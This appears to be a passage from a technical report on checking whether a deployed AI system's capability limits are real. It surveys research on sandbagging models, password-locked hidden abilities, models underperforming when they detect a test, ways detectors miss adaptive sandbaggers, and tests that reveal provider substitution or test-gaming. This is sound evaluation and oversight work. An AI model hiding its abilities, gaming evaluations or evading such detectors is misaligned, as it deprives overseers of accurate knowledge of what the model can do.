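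Laws written for AI mostly require general documentation. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a report with each new frontier model, stating the model's intended uses and any generally applicable restrictions on its use. The act also forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It doesn't require a notice with each weakened answer, and a paragraph like the one on page 13 would probably satisfy the law.

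The EU's AI Act comes closer to requiring disclosure. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to give businesses that build on those models enough documentation to understand the models' capabilities and limitations. A hidden limit is arguably one of those limitations. But the duty concerns the model, and a provider could argue that prompts and filters belong to the system around it. That argument is weaker for steering vectors and added weights, which act inside the model. The Act also requires people to be told when they are dealing with an AI, but not which model answered or whether the provider weakened it.

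General consumer law may apply more directly to a silent downgrade. The US Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive practices, which can include leaving out something that would matter to a reasonable customer. A provider that sells access to its best model and secretly delivers less risks a complaint of deception, and disclosing the limit in one paragraph of a 319-page document might not be a sufficient defence. EU rules on digital services require traders to tell consumers about certain changes during a contract, but this duty doesn't cover a limit that existed from the first day, and the rules don't protect a business like the insurer.

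None of these laws clearly requires a provider to mark each answer it has weakened, so the insurer should put that duty in its contract. The provider would have to mark every answer that a conditional limit has changed and give 30 days' notice before adding a new conditional limit. The insurer could cancel if the provider broke either requirement. In an emergency, the provider could add a limit immediately if it told the insurer the same day.

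## Testing whether the excess capability is still there

The insurer says in its public statement that a claims handler can't get a working exploit from the assistant, citing 299 failed attempts. The assistant may be unable to write exploits. But the attempts could also have failed because the testers set bad tasks, prompted the assistant poorly, or met a limit that someone else could undo, or because the model was sandbagging.

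*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes exhibiting a capability from possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers to a representative set of requests. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would make it exhibit it. A reasonable prompt doesn't supply the skill itself. For example, asking a model to act as a professional translator is reasonable, but giving it a French–English dictionary is not. Testers can prove that a model possesses a capability by finding one reasonable prompt that works, but they can't prove that it lacks the capability by trying prompts, because the next one might work.

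### Why a score may be low

| Cause | Sign | Weakness of the sign |
|---|---|---|
| Weak test | The unrestricted model fails too | That model may also need better prompts |
| Poor prompting | Scores change a lot with the wording, the tools or the number of attempts | Testers may never find the prompt that works |
| Suppressed ability | A little training on correct examples restores it | The training may have taught the model something new |
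| Sandbagging | Scores fall below chance, or drop when the model seems to be under test | A model that imitates a weaker one may show neither |
| Real inability | The model fails like one that never had the ability, even after the same training | More training might still succeed |

Sandbagging is the only cause in the table with no reliable sign. Testers can usually check for signs of the other causes if they have the unrestricted model and the weights.

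### A test procedure

1. Define the forbidden ability precisely enough that two testers would agree on whether an answer shows it.
2. Choose tasks that range from easy to hard.
3. Fix the access, time, money and skill of the assumed attacker.
4. Try to elicit the ability with prompts, tools, repeated attempts and, if the weights are available, further training.
5. Give the same tasks and help to the unrestricted model and to a model that never had the ability.

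For the insurer, an exploit could count as working if it lets a tester open a forbidden file on an isolated test machine. The testers run each exploit, so nobody has to judge whether it looks convincing. Instructions in plain English count too if another model can turn them into a working program.

An easy task might give the assistant a known flaw and a published explanation of it, while a hard task might give it only the source code. If every task is hard, both the limited and unrestricted models fail, so testers learn nothing about the limit. The mix of easy and hard tasks also affects the result, as Claude Opus 4.8's very different scores on two cyber tests showed.

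The attacker's resources determine what the testers may do. A dishonest handler has the ordinary claims screen, five requests per claim, a computer at home and access to any public model. Testers imitating him leave the filter on and attack the whole system. The assistant can't run programs, but the handler can run its code himself and paste the error message into his next request, so the testers should do that too. A thief with the weights has no filter to get past and can train the model further. Siddiqui and colleagues want capability limits to hold under adversarial elicitation, so in both cases the testers should try to defeat the limit.

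### Three models on the same tasks

Suppose the provider says it has removed exploit writing from the weights. Testers give three models the same 60 exploit tasks, then train each model on ten correct exploits and test it again on new tasks. These figures are invented:

| Model | Solved before training | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 42 | 45 |
| Limited | 2 | 39 |
| Never had the ability | 1 | 4 |

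The provider has only suppressed the skill. Training on ten examples restored nearly all of it but barely helped the model that never had it. If the limited model had solved only 5 tasks after training, that would be evidence that the skill had been removed, at least against an attacker who trains the model that much. If both models had solved 39, the examples might have taught the skill, and the comparison couldn't show whether the limited model still had it before the training.

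The unrestricted model is easy to supply. With Rauba and colleagues' rank dial, for example, the provider sets the dial to full. A model that never had the ability is harder to find. The usual substitute is a smaller model from the same family, but it is weaker at everything else too.

The insurer currently limits the model with a filter and leaves its weights unchanged. The unfiltered model is already known to be capable of producing exploits, so the insurer needs the test of the whole system. It would need the three-model comparison only if it switched to edited weights.

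### Password-locked models

To test how well elicitation works, researchers need models with a hidden ability of known size. In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues built such models by training them to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. One 7-billion-parameter coding model wrote code like a 1-billion-parameter model unless it was given the password. The researchers then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password.

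Training on a single correct example often recovered most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, such as writing code. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because each answer contains so little information. Training on examples from one subject often recovered performance on others too.

Training on poor examples recovered less of the ability, however many the researchers used. This matters for dangerous skills, because testers may not be able to write correct examples of work beyond their own ability. Reinforcement learning needs only a way to score answers, and it often recovered most of the coding ability. It did much worse in mathematics, because the locked model almost never got an answer right, so there was almost nothing to reward.

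These models were fairly easy to unlock. In a toy experiment, models that learned to hide an ability from the start of training took two to four times as many examples to unlock as models that learned to hide it later. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that success on easily unlocked models is weak evidence about harder cases.

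### The auditing game

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), the UK AI Security Institute tested detection under more realistic conditions by having two teams compete. A red team trained five models. Two of them underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were honest, but the red team trained two of them to have odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to make them look suspicious. A blue team then had to identify which models were sandbagging.

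In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and train probes, but could not train the models. It classified one of the five models correctly. It was more than 90% confident that each honest model was sandbagging, and would have deployed only Cedar, a 70-billion-parameter sandbagger that imitated an 8-billion-parameter model. One honest model was a copy of that 8-billion-parameter model with added layers that did nothing. The blue team had the original as a trusted reference, but still gave the copy a 95% chance of sandbagging. It had expected the models to be more capable than the reference, so it became suspicious when the copy was not.

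The probes pointed to Cedar, but double negatives also triggered them in an honest model, and the blue team didn't trust them enough to rely on them.

In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. Training Cedar on one correct answer raised its scores so much that the team identified it as a sandbagger. But the team now cleared Oak, the other sandbagger, which it had caught before, so it classified only two of the five models correctly. Oak underperformed only on hacking exercises. Training it on other tasks made no difference to its hacking, and the team ran out of time to train it on a hacking exercise. When the researchers later trained Oak on a single correct hacking exercise, its score rose by 35 percentage points.

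The insurer's testers have to train the model on exploit writing to find out whether it can write exploits, since training on ordinary programming may miss that ability. The size of the gain is a poor measure of hidden capability, because training can also improve the model in other ways. Training raised Oak's hacking score by more than the 13 points its password did, and the same kind of training raised the honest reference model's score by 10 points on one set of reasoning questions.

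Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend using such training to bring out a model's full performance, whether or not it was sandbagging. That suits the insurer, for whom what the assistant can do matters more than why it held back. The evidence comes from only two sandbagging models in the main game and one blue team. The red team also trained the models directly to underperform, and it may be harder to bring out the abilities of a model that hides them for reasons of its own.

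### Scores below chance

On questions with four possible answers, a model that guesses gets about 25% right. A model that scores far lower may know the answers and be avoiding them. Guessing would produce 10 or fewer correct answers out of 100 less than once in 7,000 tests. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) explains that neuropsychologists use the same principle to test people who may be feigning an impairment.

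*Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?* (Gan, Liang et al., 2026) reports that this test caught Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro underperforming after they were told to. Both scored 1.2%, far below the 25% expected from guessing. Questions with tempting wrong answers could also pull a model that is trying its best below 25%, so testers should check how a weaker model does on the same questions.

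A score at or above chance doesn't show whether a model is underperforming deliberately, because small models told to underperform often favour one answer position instead of avoiding the right answer. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) reports this of Llama-3-8B. The method also doesn't work for exploit writing. Guessing almost never produces a working exploit, so a model scores zero whether it can't write one or won't.

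### How a throttled model fails

Gan and colleagues also asked whether a deliberately weakened model makes the same mistakes as a naturally weaker one. They trained an adapter of adjustable strength that made Qwen3.5-4B imitate the smaller Qwen3-1.7B. On multiple-choice reasoning questions, they could lower the score to a chosen target with an average error of 1.9 percentage points.

However, the throttled model made different mistakes from the smaller model. At about the same overall accuracy, it still solved 41% of the hardest third of the questions, while the smaller model solved 15%. It was also biased towards the letter D, which made up 46% of its wrong answers, while the smaller model's most common letter made up 27%. At the strongest setting, D accounted for 97%. At one strong setting, correcting for this bias raised accuracy from 52.6% to 73.2%, recovering about half of what the throttle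 had removed. Much of the ability had survived, even though the provider would have hit its target score almost exactly.

These signs did not appear on other tests. When the models had to call software tools, the throttled model's mistakes closely resembled the smaller model's. On reasoning questions, two people who sorted 740 transcripts by type of error found no difference between the throttled and smaller models. The experiments used models of up to 9 billion parameters and one training run for each configuration.

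A strange pattern of errors is therefore a good reason to investigate, but a natural-looking pattern is weak evidence that the ability is gone. Any known sign is also likely to become less useful. Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) found in *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* that a detector that catches a fixed sandbagging model may miss one adapted to evade that detector.

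### When training fails to bring out the ability

Reinforcement learning often worked on password-locked models, but it failed in a more recent experiment. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B to write faulty code when a task looked like part of a safety test. The model then passed about 20% of test cases on those tasks, compared with about 65% on ordinary tasks. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct code barely changed the most strongly trained version's score on the safety tasks. A tester who saw only that result might have concluded that the model could not do better.

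Training on correct examples brought performance back to its normal level after about 100 steps. A smaller model wrote the examples, and they had passed a quality check, so for this task the testers didn't need a stronger model to write them.

Two detection methods also worked. Another language model, reading only the final answers, reliably told the sandbagging model from genuinely weaker ones. Adding small random changes to the weights, which normally damages a model, temporarily improved the sandbagging model's score. But in the Institute's game, the best improvement from these changes averaged 9% on tasks where models sandbagged and 4% where they performed well, a difference too small to rely on. Jang and colleagues' models also reasoned openly about underperforming, which probably made them easier to detect.

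These experiments don't measure how often ordinary models sandbag. Jang and colleagues found that current frontier models can reason about holding back during training if they know enough about how the training works. Taylor and colleagues think that today's models probably couldn't hide sandbagging reliably without special training, but they give no strong assurance of this. If testers can get the weights, they should train the model on correct examples of the forbidden task, because that method has the best record so far.

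### No success in 300 attempts

By the same reasoning as for flawless test claims, the highest success rate *p* that 300 independent failures leave plausible is the one that would produce them only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

If all 300 attempts fail, the testers can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 1%. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts. The true rate may be zero, but 300 failures aren't enough to distinguish zero from half a percent.

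A 1% rate is little protection against someone who can keep trying. In 1,000 attempts, he would succeed about ten times on average, and the chance that every attempt failed would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. A handler at the claims desk could make that many attempts in a five-day week. With 50 claims a day, he has 250 requests, and if he uses one per claim for the draft, he has 200 left each day.

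| Failed test attempts | Highest plausible success rate | Chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | Over 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10% |
| 58,400 | 0.005% | 5% |

Human testers can't make 58,400 serious attempts, but an automated attacker might. Limiting the number of tries is easier. If the filter alerts the security team and locks the account after ten blocked answers, an attacker with a 1% chance on each try has about a 10% chance of succeeding before the lockout.

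The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent. If the testers thought of 30 approaches and tried each ten times, the 300 attempts may provide little more evidence than 30 independent ones. A success rate of up to 9.5% would then still be plausible.

Even with independent attempts, the 1% is an average over the requests these testers made. Every request might have a small chance of working, or one kind of request in a hundred might work every time. In the second case, a handler who finds that kind, or reads about it online, succeeds every time he uses it. Real attackers may also favour requests that the testers never thought of, which the calculation doesn't cover.

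### What the insurer may conclude

The insurer should replace "can't" in its statement with a description of what testers tried without success. The statement could read, "In December 2026, four testers with a handler's access and public AI models spent 80 hours on 299 attempts and got no working exploit. With the filter off, the same testers got exploits for 42 of 60 tasks." The second sentence matters because it shows that these testers could find the ability with these tasks when nothing blocked it.

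Before the test, the insurer should decide what each result would make it do:

| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| A tester gets a working exploit with a handler's resources | Withdraw the claim, tighten the filter and test again |
| The unrestricted model fails too | Draw no conclusion; find better testers or easier tasks |
| The limited assistant does as well as the unrestricted one | Abandon the limit, because it costs corrections and withholds nothing |
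| The ability returns only after further training | Keep the limit while the provider holds the weights; choose a narrower model if the insurer hosts them |
| A public model gives the handler the same help | Stop counting the limit as protection against handlers; secure the systems they might attack |
| A filter strict enough to pass pushes correct drafts below 95% | Abandon the filter and rely on permissions and network controls |

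A single success disproves the claim, and after one success in 300 attempts, a true success rate of up to about 1.6% is still plausible. After the provider tightens the filter, the testers need to make new attempts, because the provider may have blocked only the wording that worked last time. If testers still find a working exploit after each of two or three rounds of repairs, the insurer should move the claims desk to a model that can't write exploits even with the filter off, instead of having the filter repaired again.

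## Checking a running service through its public interface

The insurer's testers could switch the filter off because they had the provider's help. Suppose in March 2027 the insurer's regulator wants to know whether the claims desk still gets the limited assistant. The regulator can send requests and read the answers with an ordinary account, but it can't see which model, settings or filters produced them.

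Most research on this problem assumes that the provider is cheating its customers by charging for a large model and serving one that is cheaper to run. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, consider substitutes such as a smaller model from the same family or a copy with less precise weights. The regulator worries instead that the provider may be serving something stronger than it claims, perhaps because an engineer removed the filter during a repair and forgot to restore it, or because customers complained about faulty drafts.

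### Strong answers and weak answers

One strong answer can refute a claim that something is impossible, as a single working exploit would have done in the insurer's own tests, but refuting a claimed ceiling on general ability takes more. Suppose the limited assistant solves 5% of a set of hard puzzles. One correct answer is consistent with that rate, but an assistant with that rate would solve four or more out of 20 only 1.6% of the time. The puzzles should be new, because even a weak model can repeat a published solution.

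Weak answers don't prove that a model is within its capability limit, because a stronger model can give weak answers too. Imitating a smaller model is easier than imitating a larger one, since it only requires getting things wrong, not solving harder problems. The password-locked models described earlier gave weak answers until the prompt included the password. A provider with both systems could also send the regulator's requests to the limited one and everyone else's to the full one. From outside, the regulator couldn't distinguish either tactic from sandbagging by the model itself.

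Test scores are also weak evidence of which model is answering. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a service that sold GPT-4o-mini but appeared to run Qwen2.5-7B. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the real GPT-4o-mini scored 44.6% and Qwen scored 42.9%. Only a mathematics competition separated them clearly, with scores of 14.4% and 3.3%.

The regulator can learn more by comparing the text of the answers with text from a reference copy, a version of the limited system that the regulator trusts. Two models that are right equally often may still word their answers differently, so a stronger model would have to match the weaker one's wording as well as its score to pass this check.

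### The Rank-Based Uniformity Test

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, designed a comparison that needs only one answer per request from the service. Applied to the claims desk, it works like this:

1. Get one draft of a claim from the service.
2. Get 100 drafts of the same claim from the reference copy, using the same settings.
3. Score every draft. At each token, the reference model ranks all possible next tokens from most to least likely. The score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens in the draft.
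4. Calculate the share of reference drafts that score lower than the service's draft.
5. Repeat this for 100 claims and check whether the shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

For example, if the tokens in a three-token draft rank 1st, 1st and 8th, the logarithms of the ranks are 0, 0 and 2.08, and the score is their mean, 0.69. Suppose there are ten reference drafts, of which six score lower and two tie. The test counts a random fraction of the ties. If that fraction is a half, the share is (6 + 1)/10 = 0.7.

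If the service runs the same system as the reference copy, its draft is just one more draft from the same source. It is equally likely to land anywhere in the order, so over many claims the shares spread out evenly. To measure how uneven they are, Zhu and colleagues use the Cramér–von Mises statistic, where *n* is the number of claims and *r*₍ᵢ₎ is the *i*-th smallest share:

*ω*² = 1/(12*n*) + Σ [(2*i* − 1)/(2*n*) − *r*₍ᵢ₎]², for *i* from 1 to *n*

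Five claims with shares of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 give 0.017, the lowest possible value. Shares of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 give 0.567. With five claims, a service identical to the reference would exceed about 0.44 only 5% of the time, so a result of 0.567 would lead the regulator to conclude that the service is different.

The test doesn't show whether the service is stronger, weaker or just configured differently, so after an alarm the regulator has to go back to hard tasks to check whether it is stronger.

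Zhu and colleagues tried the test on small open models, sending anywhere from none to all of the requests to a substitute, and averaged the detection rate over that range. The average was 86% to 90% when the substitute had hidden instructions meant to make it misbehave. It was 39% to 64% when the substitute's weights were stored in 4 bits each, and 5% to 13% with 8-bit weights, hardly better than the 5% false alarm rate. They also tried substituting different models, including larger ones for smaller ones, and their test did better than the older ones.

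Failing to detect that a service runs an 8-bit copy of a model matters to a customer who paid for full precision, but much less to this regulator. Cai and colleagues measured Llama-3-70B at 78.2% on the MMLU exam with its original weights and 77.8% with 8-bit weights, a change too small to push a model over a capability limit.

### Model Equality Testing

In 2024, Gao, Liang and Guestrin framed the problem as testing whether two sets of texts come from the same distribution, which they called Model Equality Testing. Their test counts the positions at which two texts agree. It averages this count over pairs of texts from the service, pairs of reference texts, and pairs with one text from each set, then adds the first two averages and subtracts twice the third.

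Suppose two drafts from the service agree on 12 of their first 30 tokens on average, and so do two reference drafts, but a service draft and a reference draft agree on only 9. The statistic is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6, whereas identical systems would give a value near 0. To check whether 6 is unusually large, the tester repeatedly shuffles all the drafts into two random sets and counts how often the statistic is at least 6.

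This test can flag trivial differences. Zhu and colleagues found that it flagged one company's copy of Mistral-7B in every trial because the company's software left out the space at the start of each answer. Once they restored the space, the rate fell to 21%. The test can also miss a partial substitution. Cai and colleagues found that it did no better than chance when 20% of the answers came from an 8-bit copy. The test also needs several answers to the same request, and repeated requests look odd in ordinary traffic.

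### IRIS and API-TAIL

Two tests from 2026 do much better against a provider that uses a substitute model for only some requests. The first, IRIS, was published in July in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026). The tester asks a service for random digits or strings. Language models are bad at being random, and each has its own biases. One might use 7 too often, for example, or avoid repeating a digit. The tester collects answers from the claimed model and likely substitutes, trains a classifier to tell them apart, and, before contacting the service, calculates how many requests the test needs.

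If a share *ε* of requests goes to a substitute, and a share *q* of the substitute's answers would look wrong for the claimed model, the number of requests needed to see at least one such answer with probability 1 − *δ* is about:

*m* = ln(1/*δ*)/(*εq*)

With *ε* = 10%, *q* = 90% and *δ* = 5%, the check takes 34 requests. At *ε* = 1%, it takes 333. This assumes that the claimed model almost never gives an answer that looks wrong. If the two models are hard to tell apart, halving the share can quadruple the number of requests.

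In experiments on 17 models, detecting a mixture typically took about 64 requests for a 5% share, 32 for 10% and 8 for 40%. A stricter version with 80 requests caught 85% of mixtures with a 30% share and raised false alarms 1.7% of the time. These figures cover the 218 of 272 model pairs that were distinct enough to test. The other 54 included closely related models, which an inspector would especially want to tell apart if the limited and full systems come from one family.

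*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, October 2026) allows for honest providers running the same model in different ways, for instance at different temperatures, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely tokens. It measures how surprising each answer is under the claimed model, compared with what that model would typically produce. It then finds the temperature that best fits the whole batch, to account for differences that affect every answer, and counts the answers whose surprise is still more than three standard deviations above the expected level.

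In one set-up, the test raised an alarm if more than 7 of 200 answers were that surprising. The 200 requests cost less than $0.16. Across 26 services that ran only the claimed model, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. When 10% of answers came from a substitute, the median detection rate over 16 combinations of model and set-up was 99%. The test did worst when the substitute was the claimed model's predecessor. With long answers from the developer's platform, it detected that substitution at most 7% of the time, even when the predecessor supplied a quarter of the answers.

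| Change | Rank-Based Uniformity Test (100 requests) | IRIS (80 requests) | API-TAIL (200 requests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another model | Detects it better than older tests | Detects it unless the models are close relatives | Usually detects it, but can miss a close predecessor |
| Lower precision | Often detects 4-bit weights, rarely 8-bit | Told apart 14 of 15 pairs of hosts serving the same model, probably by precision and software | Misses 4-bit weights on short answers |
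| Altered sampling settings | Detects them better than older tests | Excludes them on purpose | Mostly adjusts for them on purpose |
| Mixture of models | Detects less as the share falls | 85% detection at a 30% share | Median 99% detection at a 10% share |

Zhang, Zhang and Qin ignore changes in temperature and reasoning effort because they are concerned with cheated customers, and a dishonest reseller earns nothing extra from these changes when customers pay by the token. But the insurer's limit covers reasoning effort, so raising the effort could break the limit even if the model stays the same. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) does test for altered configurations, in experiments on 16 models from 10 families. The regulator should choose a test that also checks the settings in the provider's public statement.

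### How often services misstate their model

Substitution happens, at least among unofficial resellers. Zhang and colleagues studied "shadow APIs", which sell access to well-known models without documenting how they get it. They found 17 of these services used in 187 research papers, then tested eight models at each of three resellers. To identify each model, they sent a fixed set of questions and compared the answers with those of known models, a method called fingerprinting.

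Of the 24 combinations, 11 (45.8%) matched a different model from the one advertised. Two resellers' "GPT-5", for example, looked like GLM-4-9B, a small open model. This is evidence of substitution but not proof, because in a controlled trial with known models, fingerprinting wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions.

Four of the 11 mismatches pointed to a stronger or newer model than the one advertised. One reseller's GPT-4o-mini looked like GPT-4o, another's GPT-5-mini looked like GPT-5, and two resellers' Gemini 2.0 Flash looked like Gemini 2.5 Flash. Fingerprinting may have confused closely related models in some of these cases, but they suggest that when services substitute a model, it isn't always a cheaper one. In the controlled trial, fingerprinting missed the Gemini swap only 6% of the time.

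A regulator can't assume that a service with a matching fingerprint has matching abilities either. Gemini 2.5 Flash from all three resellers matched the real model's fingerprint, but it answered about 37% of a set of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 83.8% for Google's own service. Zhang and colleagues couldn't establish why.

The 45.8% figure is a poor guide to how the insurer's provider will behave, because an established provider with a contract has more to lose than most of the shadow API operators did. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 shadow APIs, and four had closed by the time the researchers wrote up their results.

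### Finding something to compare with

The Rank-Based Uniformity Test and API-TAIL both use the probabilities that the claimed model assigns to each token, so the tester needs a copy of that model to run. This is easy when the weights are open. But the insurer's assistant runs on a frontier model whose weights the provider keeps secret, so the regulator would have to persuade the provider to lend it a copy or let it run one on a secured machine.

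IRIS can use answers from a trusted service instead of the model's weights. But if only one company runs the model, the regulator would have to trust that company's own service.

If the regulator had attended the insurer's tests in December, it could also have saved many answers to the same requests as a reference and used Model Equality Testing to compare them with new answers in March. This would show whether the service had changed since December, but not whether the December system was what the provider claimed. The provider would also have seen the recorded requests, so it could recognise them when the regulator sent them again.

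Wherever the reference comes from, it has to include the service's system prompt, settings and filters. A copy of the bare model would respond differently from the claims assistant even if the assistant's operator were honest.

### Honest configuration drift

A service can also change without dishonesty by its provider. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, sent the same request with the same settings to six OpenAI model names 69,600 times between March and May 2026. OpenAI returned a label with each response that was meant to identify the configuration behind it. The responses for each model name carried between 37 and 223 different labels. Even for the steadiest name, a version dated May 2024, the most common label appeared on only 18.8% of responses.

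OpenAI doesn't document exactly what makes the label change, so many of these changes may have had no effect on ability. But a model's behaviour can also change under a fixed name. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o excessively agreeable, and OpenAI withdrew the update four days later. Anyone who had tested the model before the update couldn't tell whether their results still held.

An alarm is hard to interpret because a new server, a software update or a missing filter could each make a service differ from the reference. Cai and colleagues compared commercial services with their own copies of two open models, always taking the most likely token, and the outputs never matched exactly in 100 requests.

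The tester can allow for legitimate variation in settings, but the test may then miss some mixtures. Mei and colleagues recalibrated the Rank-Based Uniformity Test and Model Equality Testing to tolerate the same range of legitimate settings as API-TAIL. With 200 requests and short answers, neither recalibrated test detected any of the mixtures with a 10% share. API-TAIL also requires the tester to specify which settings are legitimate. When Mei and colleagues left out settings that discourage repetition, it falsely flagged the model developer's own service in 27% of audits.

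Repeated testing makes a false alarm more likely. If the regulator runs a test with a 5% false alarm rate every week for the six months that the limit lasts, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁶, or about 74%. The regulator should therefore plan to follow any alarm with a second, independent test. It should also ask the provider to announce configuration changes in advance so that it can update the reference.

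### Volkswagen and test recognition

A provider can deceive a regulator by behaving well only during tests, as Volkswagen did with its diesel cars. In 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that software in the cars detected official emissions tests from signs such as the speed, how long the engine had run and the position of the steering wheel, which nobody turns when a car is tested on rollers. During tests, the software switched on the full pollution controls. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had uncovered the discrepancy by driving cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment.

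An AI provider could use many similar signs to detect a test. The regulator's account may be new, its requests may arrive in a burst, and its questions may come from a published benchmark. Cai and colleagues describe how a provider could compare each request with known test questions, send the matches to the genuine model and send the rest to the substitute. A provider that cheats on a limit would send the matches to the limited system and the rest to the full system. A request for random digits, as in IRIS, would also stand out among the usual requests to a claims desk.

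Cai and colleagues concluded that no software method available in 2025 could reliably catch a provider determined to hide a model substitution. Classifiers they trained to distinguish the text of original models from that of less precise copies were right about half the time, roughly the same as guessing. Asking a model to identify itself revealed its family but not its size or precision, and a system prompt could make it give a false name. The probabilities that some services return with each token are better evidence, but a provider can stop supplying them.

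Much of this evidence concerns less precise copies of the same model, which are harder to detect than a much stronger model would be. The 2026 tests are also better at detecting mixtures of models. Even so, a provider could still recognize the test requests. Zhu and colleagues use ordinary-looking requests to avoid this, but they did not test their method against a provider that knows how it works.

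The regulator can check answers that the service has already given to real customers. The insurer keeps its claims and the drafts the service returned. In March, the regulator could pick 200 of February's claims at random and compare their drafts with the reference copy's. The provider answered those claims before anyone chose them, so it couldn't have treated them specially. To pass reliably, it would have had to use the limited system for nearly all of February's claims, which is most of what it promised. The claims contain personal details, so the regulator would need a legal right to use them and might have to do the comparison on the insurer's premises.

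A check based on past drafts can miss occasional use of the full model, however, and it can't show whether the filter is on. If 1% of requests went to the full model, there is a 13% chance that none of them would be among the 200, and API-TAIL wouldn't raise an alarm over one or two odd answers anyway. Claim drafts contain no program code for the filter to block, so they look the same whether it is on or off.

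To test the filter, the regulator needs testers who ask for exploits as a dishonest handler would. They should use ordinary handlers' accounts, write their own requests and make a few attempts a day among real claims. Ristea and Mavroudis advise testers to vary their accounts, locations and patterns of use. The provider may well recognise a request for an exploit, but the limit requires it to block every such request. The provider gains by cheating only if it can tell the regulator's requests from a dishonest handler's.

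### What the regulator could conclude

The provider's statement makes four kinds of claim, and access through the public interface tests them unequally.

| Claim | What the regulator could conclude | What it couldn't conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | With a reference copy, whether a clearly different model probably wrote a tenth or more of the sampled drafts | That the weights file is the one the provider named |
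| Settings | That something, such as the system prompt, has probably changed | That the filter is on for requests nobody tried |
| Capability | That the claim is false, if one exploit works | That the claim is true, however many attempts fail |
| Traffic | That the drafts in the sample look alike | That every request from the claims desk gets the limited system |

A working exploit is enough for the regulator to tell the insurer to suspend the assistant, whether the cause was fraud or a forgotten filter. A statistical alarm is a good reason to demand an explanation and the records of recent changes, but it isn't enough for a penalty, because a legitimate update could have caused it.

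If the regulator finds nothing, it could report that 200 drafts from February were consistent with the limited assistant and that its staff failed to get an exploit in, say, 100 attempts, but it shouldn't certify the limit on that basis. It would need evidence from the provider's machines, such as an attestation, to confirm which weights and filters are running.

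## Checking a running service with access to its machines

The regulator could learn much more about the claims desk if the provider let an inspector examine the machines that run it. The inspector could use three kinds of evidence. An attestation is a hardware-signed statement of what a machine has loaded. Recomputation means rerunning past requests on an approved copy of the system and comparing the results. A cryptographic proof shows mathematically that an answer came from particular weights, and the inspector can check it without having the weights.

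| Evidence | What the inspector has to trust | Cost | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | The chip's maker, and that nobody has tampered with the machine | Little extra computation | Available in data-centre chips now on sale |
| Recomputation | That the log is complete and the rerun machine is clean | One rerun for each sampled request | Tested on open models of up to 70 billion parameters |
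| Cryptographic proof | The mathematics, and the program that checks the proof | Roughly 40 to 90 times the computation of the answer | Research prototypes |

All three compare the service with an approved configuration. They can show that the claims desk gets Model M with filter 3, but testers still have to find out whether that combination can write an exploit.

### Attestation

For the claims assistant, an attestation would work like this:

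1. When the insurer's testers finish, the inspector records a hash of everything they tested: the weights, system prompt 12, the settings, filter 3 and the software that runs them all. A hash is the kind of fingerprint the provider's public statement mentions.
2. When a server starts, each piece of software computes the hash of the next piece before starting it. A protected part of the chip stores the hashes, and software can add to this record but can't erase it.
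3. The processor and the GPU shut everyone else, including the provider's own administrators, out of the memory that the assistant uses.
4. The inspector sends the machine a new random number. The chip signs this number together with the stored hashes, using a private key unique to that chip.
5. The inspector checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate and compares the hashes with the approved list.
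6. The signed statement also includes the machine's key for encrypted connections. The insurer's software sends claims only to a machine that holds this key.

The random number stops the provider from reusing an old statement. Without step 6, the provider could attest one machine and answer the claims desk from another.

A matching hash identifies a file, but the inspector also needs to know what the file does. Ristea and Mavroudis describe how ordinary software handles this with reproducible builds, in which the same source code always produces an identical program. The inspector can read the source code, build the program and confirm that its hash matches the one on the server. The program must also have no switch that turns the filter off while the program runs, because flipping it wouldn't change any hash.

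Attestation fails if somebody extracts the chip's private key. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack on recent Intel and AMD server processors. They used inexpensive equipment to observe traffic between the processor and its memory, and recovered keys that sign attestations. With those keys they could make an unprotected machine pass for a protected one, even in checks that covered an Nvidia GPU. The attack needs physical access to the server, and chip makers generally don't promise to prevent physical attacks. That is reasonable for customers worried about remote hackers, but the company under inspection owns the building and can reach the servers. The inspector would therefore want seals on the servers, surprise visits, and a check that each chip runs current firmware.

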